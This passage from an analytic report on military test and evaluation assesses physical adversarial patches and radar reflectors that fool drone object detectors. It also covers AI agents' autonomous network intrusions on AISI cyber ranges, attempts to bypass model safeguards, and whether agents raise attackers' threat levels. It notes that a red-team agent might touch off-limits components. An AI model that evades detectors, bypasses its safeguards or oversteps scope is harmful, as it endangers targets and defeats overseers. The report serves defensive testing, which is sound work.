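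Du, Chen and colleagues had more success at moderate heights in one of the first real-world tests of this kind, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). Woo and Lee credit their physical results to this work, and describe a white-box patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car roof. From about 40 metres above a side street, the patch cut the detector's confidence to 20–34% of normal. From a drone about 60 metres above a car park, confidence ranged from 21% to 75% of normal, depending on the car and the light. Strips on the ground around the car had worked best in simulation but did worse than the roof patch outdoors, probably because small errors in placing them matter more.

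The RAND height limit therefore isn't universal. Whether the pattern works probably depends on how many pixels it fills, which is determined by its size, the lens and the camera's resolution as well as the height. A detector with lowered confidence may also still report the car, because it reports anything above a threshold that its developers choose.

Woo and Lee's simulations include a useful control, a random pattern of the same size in the same place. They measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses vehicles, invents them or puts them in the wrong place:

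| Picture | Average precision | Cut in the detector's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 56% | – |
| Random pattern on the roof | 20% | 29% |
| Tuned pattern on the roof | 6% | 73% |
| Random strips around the car | 27% | 21% |
| Tuned strips around the car | 7% | 86% |

Woo and Lee attribute most of the damage to the tuning, and the confidence figures support this. The precision figures support it less, because the random roof pattern lowered precision by about 70% as much as the tuned one did. Much of the drop in precision therefore came simply from covering the roof.

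### Infrared and radar

Adding an infrared camera doesn't reliably stop these attacks. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a patch that hid vehicles from both visible and infrared detectors, as long as the angle between patch and camera stayed within about 50 degrees. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports success from every side at 2.5 to 20 metres, whereas some earlier methods worked only at 3 to 6 metres and within 30 degrees of straight ahead. For ordinary cameras, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that its patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. Security cameras operate at these distances, but a reconnaissance drone would usually be much further away.

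Paint makes little difference to radar, so attackers use corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back and show up as bright spots. Zhang and colleagues simulated a one-foot-wide reflector on each vehicle in a set of radar images. The model's average precision fell from 57% to 32%, but reflectors scattered at random had no effect. *SAIPAS* (2025) also simulated reflectors, but this time with full knowledge of the model under attack, and fooled one recognition model 69.1% of the time with four of them.

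Putting a reflector on a vehicle takes no knowledge of the model. It is also easy to counter. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their model on images with reflectors, its precision recovered to 56%. The reflector's bright spot might even draw attention to a vehicle that the radar would otherwise have missed.

### What GARD achieved

DARPA announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. Existing defences each stopped particular attacks, and DARPA wanted defences that would work against broad categories of attack. The Director's office followed the work and listed it in DOT&E's *GARD* (2022).

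GARD ended in fiscal 2024 without a published assessment of how well it had succeeded. A DARPA official said it had built state-of-the-art defences and given some to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, was more cautious in an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*. He doubted that any one defence could be perfect forever, expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other, and wanted developers to be able to install new defences quickly.

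GARD's most lasting results are probably its free tools, which attackers can also download. DARPA's *GARD* page lists a toolbox of attacks and defences for developers and a testbed called Armory, which Draper said was for test and evaluation teams. The tools also include the more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes from *APRICOT* (2019).

Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* suggests that defence is hard. One patch attack succeeded in 99% of tests both with and without a baseline defence, and another's success rate rose from 56% to 61% with the defence switched on. A baseline is only a starting point for comparison, so these results don't show how good GARD's best defences were. But the problem outlasted GARD. DARPA started SABER in 2025, and DARPA (2026) still lists robustness against such attacks as a research priority.

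### Camouflage and decoys

Armies already know how to hide vehicles without adversarial patterns, and Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary concealment is often cheaper, more practical and more effective. A net over a parked tank hides it from people as well as models, whichever model the enemy uses. A pattern tuned to fool a model may stop working as soon as the enemy retrains that model, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that sending out a software update takes hours.

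A tuned pattern has some advantages. It can go on a moving vehicle, and it may be enough when people check only the model's output. In the scenario Zhang and colleagues studied, analysts have time to look at only a small part of the pictures and review the model's detections. A brightly patterned tank would look odd to an analyst, but if the model misses it, analysts may never see the picture.

Decoys work by giving the analysts too much to check. An attacker needs no knowledge of the model to use an inflatable tank, as long as it looks like a real one.

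The umbrella tests included a plain photograph of the person the drone was following, which is close to a decoy. In familiar scenes the photograph scored 36%, slightly better than the simpler tuned pattern (34%) and well below the most developed one (54%). With a new person in a new place, the photograph's score fell to 13% and the most developed pattern's fell to 34%. Knowledge of the model therefore helped most when the attacker had not been able to prepare for the scene.

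### Is a soldier with paint a cyber attacker?

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that physical objects can now be used for cyber attacks, and gives the example of tape on a stop sign. On that view, a soldier who paints a tank to deceive a drone is a cyber attacker, at the nascent level in skill and equipment. GAO's definitions are about attacks on networks, which suggests that the soldier is not a cyber attacker.

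The better answer depends on where the pattern came from. A soldier who paints a tank green and brown to hide it from human observers is not a cyber attacker, even if the paint also confuses a classifier. If specialists computed the pattern to exploit a model, the soldier is carrying out the last step of a cyber operation, and the operation should be rated at the specialists' level. It should not be rated nascent just because anyone can apply the paint, in the same way that a custom-built virus should not be rated by the skill of the person who plugs in the USB stick.

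The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends adding attacks on the AI component to ordinary cyber testing, but describes strong cyber defence as the first protection against many of them. Cyber defence doesn't stop an attacker from painting a roof so that a model misreads it. Somebody still has to test for that attack, and both teams may leave it out if the cyber testers treat it as camouflage and the people running the field trial treat it as a cyber matter.

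### Levels for three kinds of pattern

GAO's definitions and the experiments suggest these levels:

| Pattern | Threat level | What a red team would need |
|---|---|---|
| A published pattern, reused | Nascent | Several published patterns, a large-format printer and a day of flights |
| A pattern tuned on a substitute model | Limited in software, moderate outdoors | A machine-learning specialist, overhead pictures of the vehicle, and a similar drone and camera for trials |
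| A pattern tuned on the actual model and tested through the actual sensor | Advanced for a protected military system, moderate if both are on sale | The weights, a working drone with its sensor, and weeks of trials before the main test |

Reusing a pattern takes no understanding of how it works. An attacker with a dozen patterns might succeed by luck, but couldn't tell which one had worked.

Calculating a pattern on a substitute model is easier than making it survive printing, sunlight and changes of angle. GARD's toolbox is free, and Woo and Lee ran their experiments on one consumer graphics card, but making the pattern survive takes pictures, trial prints and repeated flights. This work is comparable to customising malware, which GAO places at the moderate level. A red team portraying this attacker must not look at the programme's weights or training data, even if the cooperative assessment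 has produced them.

The last kind of pattern is rated advanced mostly because the model and the sensor are hard to obtain. Xie and colleagues, a university group, could test on real commercial drones because anyone can buy one. If a programme used a public model with a commercial camera, a moderate attacker could do the same. A red team that gets the weights from the programme should say so in its report. Its failure would be more informative than its success, because if a specialist with the weights, the sensor and several weeks can't hide a tank, an attacker with only a substitute model is unlikely to do better.

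Whatever level it portrays, the red team should also fly the drone over a bare vehicle, one with a random print of the same size, and one under an ordinary net. Suppose the results were these:

| Vehicle | Frames in which the drone detects it |
|---|---|
| Bare | 92% |
| Random print on the roof | 65% |
| Tuned print on the roof | 45% |
| Camouflage net | 20% |

If testers didn't also try the random print, they would attribute the whole 47-point fall to the tuning, even though 27 points came simply from covering the roof. If a net hides the vehicle better than the tuned print, an enemy would need the specialist only for vehicles that have to keep moving.

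## Do AI tools let weaker attackers do what the levels reserve for stronger ones?

AI tools now give weaker attackers much of the skill that marks the moderate level, at least against ordinary office networks. There is far less evidence that these tools can turn a weak group into an advanced attacker, which also needs knowledge of the target weapon, equipment to practise on, covert access and patience. The most important tools are AI agents, which are language models that run programs, check the results and continue until they reach a goal.

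In its definitions, GAO treats an attacker's tools and organisation as signs of ability. A group with customised malware counts as moderate partly because writing such malware used to take skilled people. If anyone can rent that skill for a few hundred dollars, a group's tools are much weaker evidence of its ability.

### Attacks since September 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a state-linked group used an AI agent to carry out most of the operation. Such a group probably had people who could have done the same by hand, so the campaign is better evidence that AI can save strong attackers labour than that it can make weak attackers strong.

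A year later, the attackers are more varied. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use software frameworks written for red teams, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks are faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC found no new kinds of weakness being exploited, and said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

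Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had made a similar point three weeks earlier. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne blamed old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find on an enormous scale, rather than new forms of attack. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

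In a notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI said attackers had been using AI to automate attacks since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The campaigns have reached several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, according to the FBI, which named no attackers or victims. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said earlier that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

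People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News. It also reports that attackers began misusing one open-source tool within weeks of its release in July. The tool disappeared from its main download site on 8 October, but this did little to stop it spreading. Of the 8,427 exposed control panels counted up to 24 November, 7,596 had first appeared after the takedown. Some of the panels belong to researchers and red teams, so the total is not a count of attackers.

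These reports are good evidence that attacks are becoming more numerous, but weak evidence that they are becoming more skilful. A limited attacker who tries a hundred networks in a day instead of one still fits GAO's definition of "limited".

### Break-ins on test networks

Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence about skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on cyber ranges and counts how often they complete a whole intrusion without human help. The results in this table come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from news reports on the same test, and from a secondary report on the spring's results, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*:

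| Range | Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company, no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
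| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The models began with a connection to the network but no login for its Windows systems. AISI told them only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research department's part of the network.

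GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. On RAND's scale for theft of model weights, a lone amateur, the lowest category, has several days and $1,000. Even GPT-6 Astra's typical run fits within both limits.

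Besides running existing tools, the models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, found that the model could discover new flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in real products, including a widely deployed database system and mobile devices. On the Homeland Security scale, exploiting unknown flaws in common, well-protected software is a mark of a moderate attacker.

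However, Zero Energy was easier to attack than a defended military network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. AISI had switched off one group of Windows security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI expects that bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve the models' results.

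The test therefore shows that attackers can now get skill cheaply. It does not show that an agent could avoid detection by a trained unit, and AISI did not measure how much an agent would help a beginner.

### Who can use the strongest models?

AISI tested both Astra models with their safeguards disabled, which the public can't do. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still succeeds, but a long intrusion takes many requests, and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky.

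Open models are a more lasting problem, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in AISI's cyber tests, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. If the old gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, a comparable open model would arrive between about May and September 2027. AISI warns that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

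This probably explains why the NCSC sees familiar weaknesses in real attacks while AISI sees new techniques in the laboratory. Many real attackers are using cheaper models, or commercial ones with safeguards. The claim that a limited attacker has access to new flaws is therefore partly a forecast, though it may come true in less than a year.

### Are the lower levels merging?

The case for merging the limited and moderate levels is strongest if the scale measures technical skill. An agent framework is a publicly available tool, and with a strong enough model it can write custom software. The same person could then fit the limited level because they downloaded public tools, and the moderate level because those tools wrote custom software for them.

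The opposing argument is that the levels also stand for things that an agent can't supply. The nine aspects on the Homeland Security scale make it possible to check this. The judgements below are inferences from the 2026 evidence, not official ratings:

| Aspect | What an AI agent adds | Does it still separate attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| General technical knowledge | New flaws in common software | Barely, between limited and moderate |
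| Software | Tools built or repaired during the attack | Barely, except for malware in firmware |
| Planning | A route through one network, given only a goal | Yes, for several coordinated operations |
| Knowledge of the target's network | Rapid learning once connected | Yes, if the network is isolated |
| Knowledge of the target's operations | Faster reading of stolen documents | Yes, because someone must steal them |
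| Hardware | Help with design and analysis | Yes |
| Infrastructure | Little | Yes, especially covert access at close range |
| Stealth | Unproven against active defenders | Probably |
| Persistence | Cheap work around the clock | Yes, if defenders can find the intruder |

The persistence row is less certain than it looks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical price of about $11 an hour, an agent could work day and night for about $260 a day. On the Homeland Security scale, round-the-clock monitoring and control marks an advanced attacker, presumably because it used to take shifts of skilled staff. The difficult part now is staying hidden, and an agent's speed can give the attacker away. The FBI lists rapid decisions and quick changes to failed requests among the signs of an AI agent. An attacker can slow the agent down, but that gives up some of the advantage of using one.

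With cheap AI labour, the scale's values for time and money also no longer match. Two thousand hours of an agent's time would meet the advanced value in the hardware row but cost about $22,000, which is at the limited level in the same row. An agent can't solder a test rig or capture a radio, so the scale would need to count workbench hours separately from computing hours.

OpenAI calls its own threshold for dangerous cyber ability "Critical". A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. The definition requires more skill than GAO's moderate level, but it doesn't cover secret intelligence,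 physical access or months of patience, so a militia with a Critical model would still lack an insider at the contractor.

The limited and moderate levels are therefore merging for attacks on ordinary computer networks, while the advanced level remains distinct. The effect on attacks against weapons is harder to judge. Cooling Tower is closer to a vehicle's control equipment than an office network is, and the later Mythos model solved it in only three of ten runs. That result predates the Astra models, but a military data link that appears in no public manual would probably be harder to attack than Cooling Tower.

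Advanced attackers also have agents. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents showing that the US military is trying to use autonomous agents to hack its adversaries, and other states are unlikely to ignore the idea. The NCSC expects attackers' speed, scale and efficiency to change much more than their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). A foreign intelligence service could give its agents stolen design documents and a captured radio, so it may stay as far ahead of a criminal gang as it is now, even if both become more capable.

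The same reasoning applies to attacks on a drone's classifier. An agent could probably do part of the machine-learning specialist's work of tuning a deceptive pattern on a substitute model. It couldn't fly the outdoor trials or obtain the drone's sensor, and those two requirements account for most of the difference between the moderate and advanced levels for evasion.

### Agents on the red team

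Red teams lack time and experienced operators, and AI agents could ease both shortages. In the 336 hours of a two-week test, one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could finish about 21 typical runs on a network like Zero Energy, while the human operators worked on the parts of the weapon that an agent handles badly.

DOT&E anticipated this in its fiscal 2018 report, which said that automation, "and even artificial intelligence", was beginning to change the cyber domain profoundly, as ExecutiveGov reported. Congress then required a demonstration programme for automated security validation tools in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022. DOT&E listed the programme as complete in its fiscal 2024 report, in a table that records only the status of each task.

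By fiscal 2025 DOT&E was working on AI-enhanced tools for red teams. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its report for that year, said cyber test teams still needed to know more about AI-based attack and defence. The report's introduction called for sustained investment in test facilities that can imitate AI-enabled threats. These stated needs don't establish how well an automated attacker would do against a weapon.

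HigherGov, a site that compiles government budget information, describes Army red-team work on testing new AI and machine-learning technologies against realistic threats. This work is more about attacks on AI than attacks by AI. Army Cyber Command has also "mapped out" a Cyber Protection Team made up of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Such a team would defend networks, so it could make a red team's job harder.

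An AI agent would also bring problems that a human operator doesn't. An agent that chooses its own route might scan or touch an off-limits component before a person could stop it, so the red team would need to put technical barriers around such components or use a laboratory copy of the system. The team would need a model without the safeguards in public versions, running on computers approved for secret data. An agent with no access to intelligence on a particular adversary would attack like a generic expert, but the test is supposed to portray that adversary's validated methods.

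### Consequences for the advanced-threat rule

Under the Director's guidance, an advanced threat is already appropriate for every system, so AI tools that make weaker attackers more skilled are no reason to raise the level. But these tools do weaken the case for exceptions, such as testing a payroll system against only a moderate attacker, because intelligence on criminal gangs could be out of date within months if the gangs start using better models.

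Difficulty grades are a more immediate problem, because they depend on how much training and support a technique requires. Suppose a red team broke into a radio in 2022 with an exploit that took a specialist three weeks to write, and testers graded the exploit's difficulty "high". If an agent can now write the same exploit overnight for someone with no training, the grade should be "low", even though the radio hasn't changed. Testers should date each grade and state whether they assumed the attacker had AI help. Programmes that left a flaw unfixed because only a nation-state could exploit it should recheck that judgement.

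The same shift complicates contracts. If a contractor agrees to protect a radio against a tier 3 attacker, such attackers may be able to do more by the time of the test than they could at signing. The obligation would be clearer if the contract listed the abilities the radio must withstand, such as writing custom malware or exploiting unknown flaws in its operating system, instead of a tier number.

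Portraying an advanced threat without AI agents is also becoming unrealistic. The FBI points out that periodic penetration tests measure only how well an organisation resists attacks at human speed, and it recommends automated testing as well. An adversarial assessment could include one attack at human speed and one at an AI agent's speed. A unit that needs six hours to isolate a compromised server might contain a careful human team but lose the whole network to an agent as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. The FBI recommends automating the first steps of containment and having people review them afterwards. On a weapon, testers would have to check that an automatic response doesn't shut down something the crew needs in combat.
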